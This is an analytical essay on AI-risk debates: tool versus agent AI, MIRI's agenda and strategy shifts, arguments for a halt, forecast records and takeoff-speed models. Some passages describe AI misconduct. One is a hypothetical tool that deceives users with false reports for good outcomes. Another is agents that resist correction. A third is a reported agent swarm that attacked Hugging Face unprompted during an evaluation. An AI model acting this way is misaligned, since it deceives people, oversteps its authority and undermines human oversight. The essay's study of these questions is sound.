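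LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky* records that Karnofsky's post became the most upvoted article ever on LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both wrote replies. After reading a draft, Muehlhauser had already conceded that Karnofsky's complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

Yudkowsky argued that giving advice is harder than it sounds. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Its users can't confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to take the advice on trust. The programmers might tell the tool to recommend only plans that people can understand, but they would need a precise measure of understanding. If the tool scores its reports by how good the outcome is, it may choose a false report because believing it leads people to a good outcome. Scoring reports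 only by accuracy avoids that problem, but the tool may then ignore how an accurate report affects its reader. Designing a safe tool would therefore need much the same expertise as designing a Friendly agent.

He also denied that software naturally works by giving advice. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the delay of waiting for a human often outweighs the benefit. Large language models have since given each side some support. They became very general without obviously pursuing goals of their own, much as Karnofsky expected of tools, but developers then connected them to other software and let them carry out long tasks.

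The dispute also depends on the single-event assumption. If people can check a tool's advice against results and reject bad advice, they get many attempts. If they can't understand the advice, or if someone else's agent can seize control while they deliberate, an advisory system helps them less. Karnofsky's answer to the last danger was to stop people from launching such agents, which a theory of Friendliness would not do.

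### Joining the problems

Karnofsky continued to press MIRI on its strategy. In the October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, he said he had often complained about that strategy to the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, but admitted that he did not really know what MIRI was working on or why. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that for some time he had thought he disagreed with most of MIRI's supporters mainly about how to treat tiny chances of enormous benefits.

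Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical programme in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). They began by arguing that human intelligence produced the tools and strategies people use to control their environment, and that a superintelligent system would probably develop its own. They concluded that anyone developing such a system, or one that could help create it, had to be cautious.

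The agenda addressed three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. An answer to one is of little use without the others. An agent that reliably pursues the wrong goals is more dangerous than an incompetent one. Specifying better goals reduces the danger, but no one can count on specifying them perfectly, so the agent must also accept correction. It must still accept correction after it rewrites itself, which again requires goals that remain stable.

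Soares and Fallenstein named one part of the programme "Vingean reflection", after Vinge's point that people can't predict exactly what a smarter mind will do. An agent that builds a smarter successor likewise needs grounds for trusting the successor's decisions without knowing what they will be. The tiling agents were meant to make this problem precise.

The agenda changed the question about values more than it changed the other two. CEV was a proposal about whose wishes should count and how. Soares and Fallenstein wrote more about how a machine could learn what people value from examples and notice when the examples were ambiguous. A machine needs this ability whether it serves one person or all of humanity.

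### What was proved and what was abandoned

The programme produced real mathematics, although some of the clearest results have little to do with superintelligence. In 2014 Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and others used Löb's theorem to show how two programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Both do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let *X* be the statement "both programs cooperate". If *X* is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so *X* is true. The programs' logic can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove *X*. Andrew Critch later extended the approach to programs with limited computing power, in a paper that MIRI belatedly announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

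The theorem that stops an agent from trusting its successor can help two agents trust each other. Researchers still cite the work on tiling, including in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026). But none of these results shows how to build a powerful AI that keeps its goals and accepts correction.

In 2017 MIRI shifted much of its effort to new research that it kept mostly secret. It hoped to find foundations for AI that could replace machine learning based on gradient descent, the standard method of training a system by many small adjustments. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the research, and the institute looked for a new strategy.

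This verdict was about the secret research from 2017, not the 2014 agenda. MIRI continued to publish work closer to the older agenda, including new models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty, but it did not claim that this work had solved the agenda's central problems. Soares was unsure whether the researchers had carried out the secret project badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right because they have not seen most of the research.

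Soares also gave a reason for stopping that applied even if the ideas were sound. The work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how difficult he thought alignment was. He saw the field as "working under a deadline" and thought slow projects should make way for ones with a real chance of influencing how people build the first AGI systems. On this view, a correct theory would be of little use if it came after those systems. The expectation of a decisive event had helped MIRI choose its problems, and it now gave the institute a reason to drop research that some of its staff still believed in.

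## Three views of urgency: hurry, do the research first, or halt development

When Soares spoke of a deadline for alignment research, he was treating superintelligence as an event after which it would be too late to finish the work. A forecast sets a deadline only when something has to be finished before the predicted event, as when a dam has to be repaired before a flood.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years, and that researchers need 10 years to complete a theory of how to make it safe. The chance that they finish too late is one half. It falls to a quarter if they need only 5 years, or if they still need 10 but superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 40 years.

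The example is much simpler than the real problem. A finished theory is useless if the builders ignore it. The two timetables also affect each other, since safety research may speed up AI, and slowing AI may leave safety researchers without realistic systems to study. Most importantly, the example treats every late finish as a complete failure, which is reasonable only if people can't correct the machine after it arrives.

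People have used the same kind of deadline to argue for three policies. The early singularitarians wanted to hurry, because they hoped to have superintelligence before anyone had nanotechnological weapons. After 2002 Yudkowsky wanted to finish the safety research first, which in the example means shortening the 10 years that research takes. MIRI and many others now want to halt development, which means lengthening the 20 years that development takes.

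### Safety against speed: Bostrom's calculation

The best-known argument for putting safety before speed, Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), doesn't depend on any date. It begins with what looks like an argument for haste. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ human lives per century, and each second of delay in colonising it would lose about 10²⁹ lives. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

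Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though the losses from delay, considered alone, would favour speed. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if humanity's future could last a billion years, starting it ten million years late loses 1 per cent of it. An extra percentage point of existential risk loses just as much in expectation. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

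This conclusion depends on the moral assumptions that creating additional happy people counts as a benefit, that the benefits add up however many people there are, and that a life does not count for much less because it comes later. Bostrom thought one could relax the last two somewhat without changing the result.

The first assumption matters more. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist, and failing to create someone is no loss. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom considered this a disaster, but roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. He also thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some people alive in 2003 could live long enough to enjoy the cosmic future. They would need advanced technology to arrive before they died, so someone with this view has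 a reason to want speed and must weigh it against safety. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing develops this person-affecting argument, so it is less of a reversal than it first appears.

The figure of ten million years also assumes that a civilisation that survives the present will probably last a very long time. If it had a 1 per cent chance of destruction every century, it would last 10,000 years on average, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth only about a century of delay. Even a century is far longer than any delay people are seriously discussing. The weaker part of the case for research first is the claim that a ten-year delay would reduce the risk by a percentage point.

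### Is this Pascal's wager?

In a 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's decision to stop, Phil Goetz compared Friendly AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The possible loss of the whole universe seemed to him to have the same role in the argument as Pascal's infinite reward. Another commenter observed that similar reasoning could have delayed the water wheel, since it had some chance of leading indirectly to humanity's downfall.

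Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal's argument has two faults that the case for Friendly AI lacks. Pascal gave no good reason to think Christianity more probable than an opposite religion that saves only non-Christians. Anyone who accepts his reasoning can also be swayed by any idea that promises a large enough reward. A later commenter, Tim Freeman, thought this reply was not enough, because someone who accepts infinite rewards would have to consult every possible god before eating an apple. He preferred to limit how good or bad any outcome can be.

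Whether the comparison to Pascal's wager is fair depends on the probabilities. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and a research programme could lower that to 9, the programme can be justified without Pascal's reasoning. But Bostrom's arithmetic also applies to tiny changes. If reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies ten million years of delay, reducing it by one in a billion justifies a year. Few people would accept another year of deaths that superintelligence might have prevented in exchange for a reduction too small to measure.

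In the same discussion, Carl Shulman made the more practical point that people can already spend money to reduce other extinction risks, such as asteroid impacts, and can estimate those risks fairly well. If the danger from AI were small enough, the money would be better spent there. Supporters of AI safety therefore have to show that their work compares well with these alternatives, and the size of the stakes alone isn't enough to show it.

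### Legg's objection to doing the research first

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took part in the same 2008 discussion in the comments on an essay. He expected powerful AI to exist before anyone had solved Friendliness, so he thought anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things.

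Yudkowsky replied that programmers cannot add Friendliness to a finished AI as a module. He regarded Friendly AI research as ordinary AI research with a large class of unstable designs ruled out. He said he had already worked out a few basic problems that looked fatal to him, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He advised forgetting about rivals and "the ticking clock", because being short of time does not make the problem easier.

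This didn't answer Legg's worry. He pointed out that Yudkowsky led one small group among many, and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg thought the group's work was unlikely to affect humanity's future unless it finished first. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it. If somebody was going to launch a superintelligent machine anyway, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

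Vladimir Nesov answered that a plan with a known 1 per cent chance of success counts as a Friendly AI design, though maybe not a very good one, and that people should use it if doom is otherwise 99.9 per cent certain. He objected only to launching a machine without any grounds for thinking it might turn out well.

A commenter named Yvain suggested that a careful project that is ahead of its rivals should continue its research until the last moment when it is still confident of beating them. The difficult question is how much research is enough to make launching better than waiting.

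This rule can lead to an alarming result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful project's AI has a 30 per cent chance of being safe, and its rival's has a 1 per cent chance. Another year of research would raise the careful project's chance to 35 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival launches during that year. If the first launch decides everything, waiting gives a 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 1, or about 28, per cent chance of a safe outcome, which is lower than the 30 per cent from launching now. Under this rule, the careful project should therefore launch at once, even though its AI will probably kill everyone.

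The careful project's only reason to launch so early is its rival. If someone could stop both projects, the careful one could wait until its chance of success was much higher. Legg and Yudkowsky mostly argued about what a single group should do, but the stronger response to Legg's objection is to change the race, which requires governments.

### MIRI's change of mind about governments

The Singularity Institute at first had no interest in that solution. In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky was ready to evade regulation, and in *Creating Friendly AI* he predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He also thought rules were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to cope with Friendliness.

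In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who later wrote *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, called this a fundamental error. He argued that researchers would not choose the machine's values. The most powerful AI would run on a five-billion-dollar computer owned by a corporation or a government, not on a researcher's five-thousand-dollar desktop, and the owner would build it to pursue profit, or political and military power. An idealistic researcher who made the crucial discovery could not prevent this, because wealthy organisations would read the published work, buy it or seize it.

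Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could protect everyone else, by getting governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development. He compared such regulation to the rules for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He complained that the institute's design guidelines left programmers to define terms such as "good" and "mistaken", so a company could define them to suit itself. In the debate that followed, he accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process.

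He was right about who would own the most capable systems. But he wanted to regulate the values of powerful AI, not stop people from building it. Goertzel suggested during the debate that the main disagreement was about how quickly the singularity would develop. This is plausible, because an agency can inspect a project that needs years and an enormous computer, but it has little chance of regulating a small program that becomes superintelligent before anyone notices it.

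Twenty years later, the institute was asking governments for much more than Hibbard had. Malo Bourgon announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree, it wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

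MIRI changed its policy because it had become more pessimistic about anyone finding a technical solution in time and more hopeful about politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and they thought safety research had made little progress compared with what was necessary. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. On the political side, the public had responded more reasonably than MIRI expected when Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The heads of three leading AI companies had also signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

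MIRI had come to partly agree with Legg that building powerful AI would take less time than making it safe. But it concluded that nobody should build such AI, whereas Legg had wanted to help the first builders.

Malo Bourgon wrote that MIRI's policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. One staff member argued in a dissenting footnote that MIRI's comparative advantage was still research, including research that regulators could use. A reader worried that MIRI would fail in politics and only discourage people from technical work.

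MIRI didn't want to halt development forever. Malo Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted people to use the halt to enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading minds, so that smarter humans could work on alignment. Several readers doubted this part of the plan because the halt would have to last for decades if uploading is decades away, and because an uploaded human with superhuman powers might be dangerous too.

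*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) was blunter. Its objective was "Shut it Down", and Duleba wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent disaster. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) already included the sentence that became the title of the institute's best-known book. Harlan quoted it in a summary of an argument by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, who wanted the United States to lead an alliance to halt progress instead of racing for superintelligence.

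Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Developers train a modern AI instead of programming its goals, and the authors think the resulting AI will have strange goals that nobody intended. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence. The authors therefore want an international treaty that stops superintelligence development everywhere, with governments prepared to enforce it.

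The argument for a halt is strong if one accepts the authors' estimate of the danger. The safety a halt provides depends on how long it lasts. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting the ten years that researchers need in the invented example. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of collapse, that rises to about 90 per cent. A halt that collapses early could be worse than none, because rivals might then restart in a hurry, with less trust in each other and better hardware.

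### Calls for a halt or a slower pace since 2025

The demand for a halt has spread well beyond MIRI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They do not ask for a halt to AI in general or predict when superintelligence will arrive.

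The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) also urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports a wider appeal to stop work on frontier AI, the most capable general systems.

Some people who build these systems now want to slow down without stopping. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, linked to it in his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within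 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, which makes a slower pace easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. The article also reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Altman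 agreed with the call for pacing.

Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument resembles Legg's point that safety research needs a concrete system to study. In 2026 he thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In the invented example, delaying every arrival date by two years lowers the chance of being too late only from 50 to 40 per cent. The delay would help more if researchers can now learn in two years what would once have taken them ten, which is roughly what Amodei has to believe.

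World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations later that month. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination. But he wrote in *Statement* (2026) that the situation was urgent enough to require "practical solutions".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a stop or a pause. He considered either one infeasible, and undesirable because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general.

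The companies have taken some small steps. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards required before it crosses each threshold. A six-week delay is negligible over 20 years, but it is about an eighth of a year, which is more significant over the 6 to 12 months that worried Amodei.

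Politicians who want a ban have cited similar warnings from the industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year would matter greatly. He urged the industry to change course and rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, a central premise of the early case for haste, but he did not call for a ban. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Hinton had recently said Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

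### Which of these positions depend on a single decisive event?

Few of the positions require all three parts of the single-event assumption. Proponents do not list their assumptions in this form, so some of the entries below are interpretations.

| Position | Sudden arrival | First system decides | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Yudkowsky's policy of research first, 2008 | Makes it more urgent | Largely required | Required |
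| MIRI and the 2025 book | Makes the case stronger | Not required | Required |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not required | Not required | Makes the case stronger |
| Amodei's pacing | Requires fast progress, but no sudden jump | Not required | Only for the worst outcomes |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Hard to apply if arrival is sudden | Not required | Not required |

The policy of doing the research first relies most heavily on the assumption that the first system will decide everything. If it does, a small group with a correct theory can save the world by building that system. If many systems arrive over many years, the group has to persuade all their builders to use its theory.

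In a conversation with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky said that the Singularity Institute's work would be relevant only if AI had a "hard takeoff", a very rapid increase in capability. He expected people working with computers to surpass unaided human abilities in any field, including the study of intelligence, before computers did so alone. Such teams might develop tools that made the institute's early research obsolete before anyone built the AI that research was meant for. He also thought that one person with a computer might gain control of some extremely powerful technology before then.

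The case for a halt depends much less on which superintelligence comes first. If every superintelligence would kill everyone, a second one would be as bad as the first, whether it took a week or ten years to develop. The case does require that people couldn't recover from the mistake. A slow transition would weaken it only if people could use the time to notice the problem and stop.

Miotti's phrase "another warning shot" also implies that dangerous systems can fail visibly before the final disaster. People who expect no warning have to argue for a halt from theory alone. The attack on Hugging Face gave Amodei good empirical evidence that AI agents can coordinate on harmful actions nobody requested, though it can't show that a later failure would be irreversible.

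Vinge feared a sudden takeoff but held none of the three views. Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff that might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He found it difficult to be optimistic about that but was hopeful about a transition that took years. He thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile. Despite his earlier doubts about enhanced humans, he suggested improving human intelligence so that researchers could keep up with events for longer.

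### The record of predicted dates

Any deadline is only as good as the forecast behind it, and several of the forecasts in this history have failed.

| Forecast | Year made | Predicted date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | More likely than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | 1993 | Within 30 years | Missed |
| Vinge: range outside which he would be surprised | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
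| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology | 2000 | Even odds by 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: AI, without unusual effort | 2000 | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI, then the singularity | 2005 | 2029 and 2045 | Open |
| MIRI researchers: artificial general intelligence | 2023 | Median of about 2032 | Open |

The 2010 date in "The Plan to Singularity" was a target rather than a forecast. The project never went ahead in the planned form, so the missed date is weak evidence of how fast AI can develop. The target seemed necessary because of a forecast that nanotechnology would arrive early, and that forecast was wrong.

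A single missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave even odds, because half of such forecasts should fail. Several failures in the same direction are weaker evidence than they look, because until the event happens, only forecasts that were too early can fail. The forecasters also relied on similar reasoning about computer hardware, so their failures are not independent.

Missed dates should still reduce confidence in a forecast. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives in the next 20 years, spread evenly, and a 50 per cent chance that it comes later or never. If ten years pass without it, the chance that it arrives within the original 20 falls from one half to one third. But the chance that it arrives in the next ten years has risen from one quarter to one third. Someone can therefore admit that the early forecasts were poor and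 reasonably worry more about the coming decade than they did before.

People who expect slow progress have also made mistakes. The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote in 2021 that AI could not create or plan strategically and would probably still struggle with both in 2041. Wood discusses Lee's list of AI's limitations in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, and thought that AI was already doing some of the things on it. Business Standard reports that in October 2026 Anthropic said one of its models had designed quantum circuits, some of them more than ten times better than published ones, without human input between attempts. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it is hard to reconcile with Lee's prediction.

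Wood explains why such dates are hard to estimate. Suppose AI lacks seven abilities that humans have, and researchers try to add one. This may prove harder than they expected, they may succeed but still lack the other six, or the same solution may also supply several others. Nobody knows in advance which will happen, so he thinks it is a mistake to insist either that general AI cannot arrive before 2030 or that it must arrive by some later date.

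He still considers the matter urgent because AI could plausibly arrive early and governments and companies are slow to adopt new rules. No number of missed dates would refute this argument, which helps its supporters but also makes it hard to test. To decide how much to give up for an earlier start, people still need at least a rough probability that AI will arrive early.

Forecasts for safety research have been no better. In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected Friendliness to take little extra effort. More than 20 years later, which was far longer than its founders had expected to have, it reported that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed. In the invented example, the estimate that the theory will take 10 years to complete is therefore at least as doubtful as the estimate that the machine will arrive in 20.

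## Would the transition be sudden or gradual?

Someone who knew exactly when human-level AI would arrive would still not know how long the takeoff from there to superintelligence would last, or how much time people would have to correct a mistake.

People on both sides agree that AI can help build better AI. They disagree about whether each improvement brings the next one sooner, and about whether constraints such as a shortage of chips or slow experiments will hold the process back.

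### The doubling series

In November 1996 Yudkowsky gave the Extropians a very short argument for a sudden transition. Computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years:

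2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

He concluded that computer power "goes to infinity" four years after machines match human researchers, even if the machines never become any cleverer.

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. A post later that day defended Yudkowsky on the first point, arguing that extra speed is enough if the machines already match human intelligence. Eugene Leitl denied Yudkowsky's starting premise and claimed that computer hardware was already close to saturation. He was wrong at least about the date, since chips kept improving for decades.

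The strongest objection is Hanson's demand for more detail about the doublings. Suppose that engineers spend one of the two years designing a better chip and the other building the factory and making the chip. Faster researchers shorten only the design work, so the doublings take 2 years, 1½ years, 1¼ years and so on, but never less than one year. Computer power grows at most twice as fast as before and never becomes infinite.

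### A simple growth model

A standard equation makes the disagreement more exact:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *Iᵏ*

Here *I* is AI capability, *c* sets the initial speed of progress, and *k* measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. With *I* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.5, capability develops as follows.

| Years | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
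| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | No finite value |

If *k* is below 1, capability keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *k* is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *k* is above 1, the percentage rises, and capability in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. The doubling series has a *k* of 2 because the computers being made faster also do the work of speeding them up.

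The model leaves out nearly everything people argue about. It treats capability as one number, although an AI might become superhuman at programming long before it can run a laboratory. It holds *c* fixed, although *c* stands for the money, chips and people that go into research, which have grown enormously. It also holds *k* fixed, although feedback could strengthen as machines take over more of the work and weaken as the easy discoveries run out. It includes no delays or physical limits, so it must fail at some point before capability becomes infinite.

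Even the value of *k* depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so a researcher who measures the logarithm will find a *k* of 0 instead of 1. A straight line on a graph of AI progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the units mean.

### Two arguments for an explosion

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

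1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to continue. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained that he refused to define any of the three terms. The definitions above partly address this complaint, but they don't include a scale for measuring the distance from a mouse to a human and finding the same distance above Einstein.

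Chalmers supported the last premise by applying Good's reasoning to one generation of machines after another. He recognised that this works only if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first generation improved on its predecessor by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on, then even after infinitely many generations the machines would be only about 21 per cent better than at the start.

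In his reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers defined a singularity as a *rapid* rise to superintelligence. But his premises give little reason to expect the rise to take days rather than decades. That conclusion also requires something like the doubling series, which he discussed separately as a "speed explosion".

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (Yudkowsky, 2013) asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to increase its intelligence. Yudkowsky's best-known evidence was human evolution. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have a broadly similar design, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Natural selection produced this change without ever-increasing selection pressure, so Yudkowsky inferred that the returns to better brains do not fall steeply, at least in that range. He didn't claim to have proved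 that an intelligence explosion would follow. He wanted each side of the debate to express its view as a curve of returns on investment, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves.

In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why small differences in the returns on self-improvement might matter so much. He compared an AI improving itself to the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission set off 1.0006 others on average. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements of the same size, one improvement sets off about 1,700 before the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely. Observers would find it very hard to tell these two cases apart at the start.

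### The case for a gradual transition

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson thought the world economy had sped up enormously twice, with the arrival of farming and of industry, and that machine intelligence might bring a third jump, after which the economy would double within weeks or months. He expected this to happen across the whole economy, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might improve itself until it was more powerful than everyone else combined.

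Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small innovations spread across many firms. In his view, a capable mind mostly consists of accumulated knowledge and tools, and hardly anyone develops all of these alone. Firms also buy, copy and leak discoveries, so a large lead rarely lasts. Yudkowsky replied that all these firms employed human brains, and none of their inventions had improved the brain's basic design. No past innovator had been able to redesign itself, he argued, so the pattern Hanson described might not apply to the first one that could.

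So far the AI industry looks more like what Hanson expected, with several companies selling models of similar ability. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once a machine does most of the work of improving itself.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the gradual view a testable definition. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had.

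Paul Christiano's main reason for expecting a gradual transition was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. People will already be using it for whatever it does well, including research, so the better version will arrive in a world that has already changed. He also disputed that the evolution of humans from apes shows that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. He argued that natural selection was not optimizing chimpanzees for technological ability, so it could leave easy improvements untouched for millions of years. AI companies try to make every generation of their products useful, so they are much less likely to overlook such improvements.

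Christiano's definition concerns economic output, which may lag far behind what AI can do. If a company took its AI from human level to superintelligence in six months without selling anything, the takeoff could be fast by this definition even though each improvement was small.

In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Sam Altman described the transition as gradual. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that people would get used to each new wonder and soon expect the next. He argued that from any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks vertical and the path behind looks flat. He described AI tools that help researchers build better AI as a "larval" form of self-improvement, and noted that progress would be quite different if researchers could do ten years' work in a year or a month.

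Doing ten years' work in a month is a 120-fold acceleration, which would be gentle only if other people could keep up. Altman's point about the curve also assumes that progress stays exponential, whereas with a *k* above 1 the curve ahead does get steeper.

### Two kinds of scepticism

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback can last long enough to matter. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), he argued that good ideas become harder to find, that a process can move only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that faster hardware has not made machines proportionally more intelligent. Chess programs and weather forecasts, for example, improved at a roughly steady pace while computing power grew exponentially for decades. He also thought the singularity hypothesis was an extraordinary claim that needed far better evidence than its defenders had given.

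Economists have documented that ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because diminishing returns would prevent one only if they were steep enough to outweigh the growth of the research workforce. Over that period, research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year while the density of chips grew by about 35 per cent. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, as it might if the researchers were programs running on the chips, their number would have grown much faster than the number needed.

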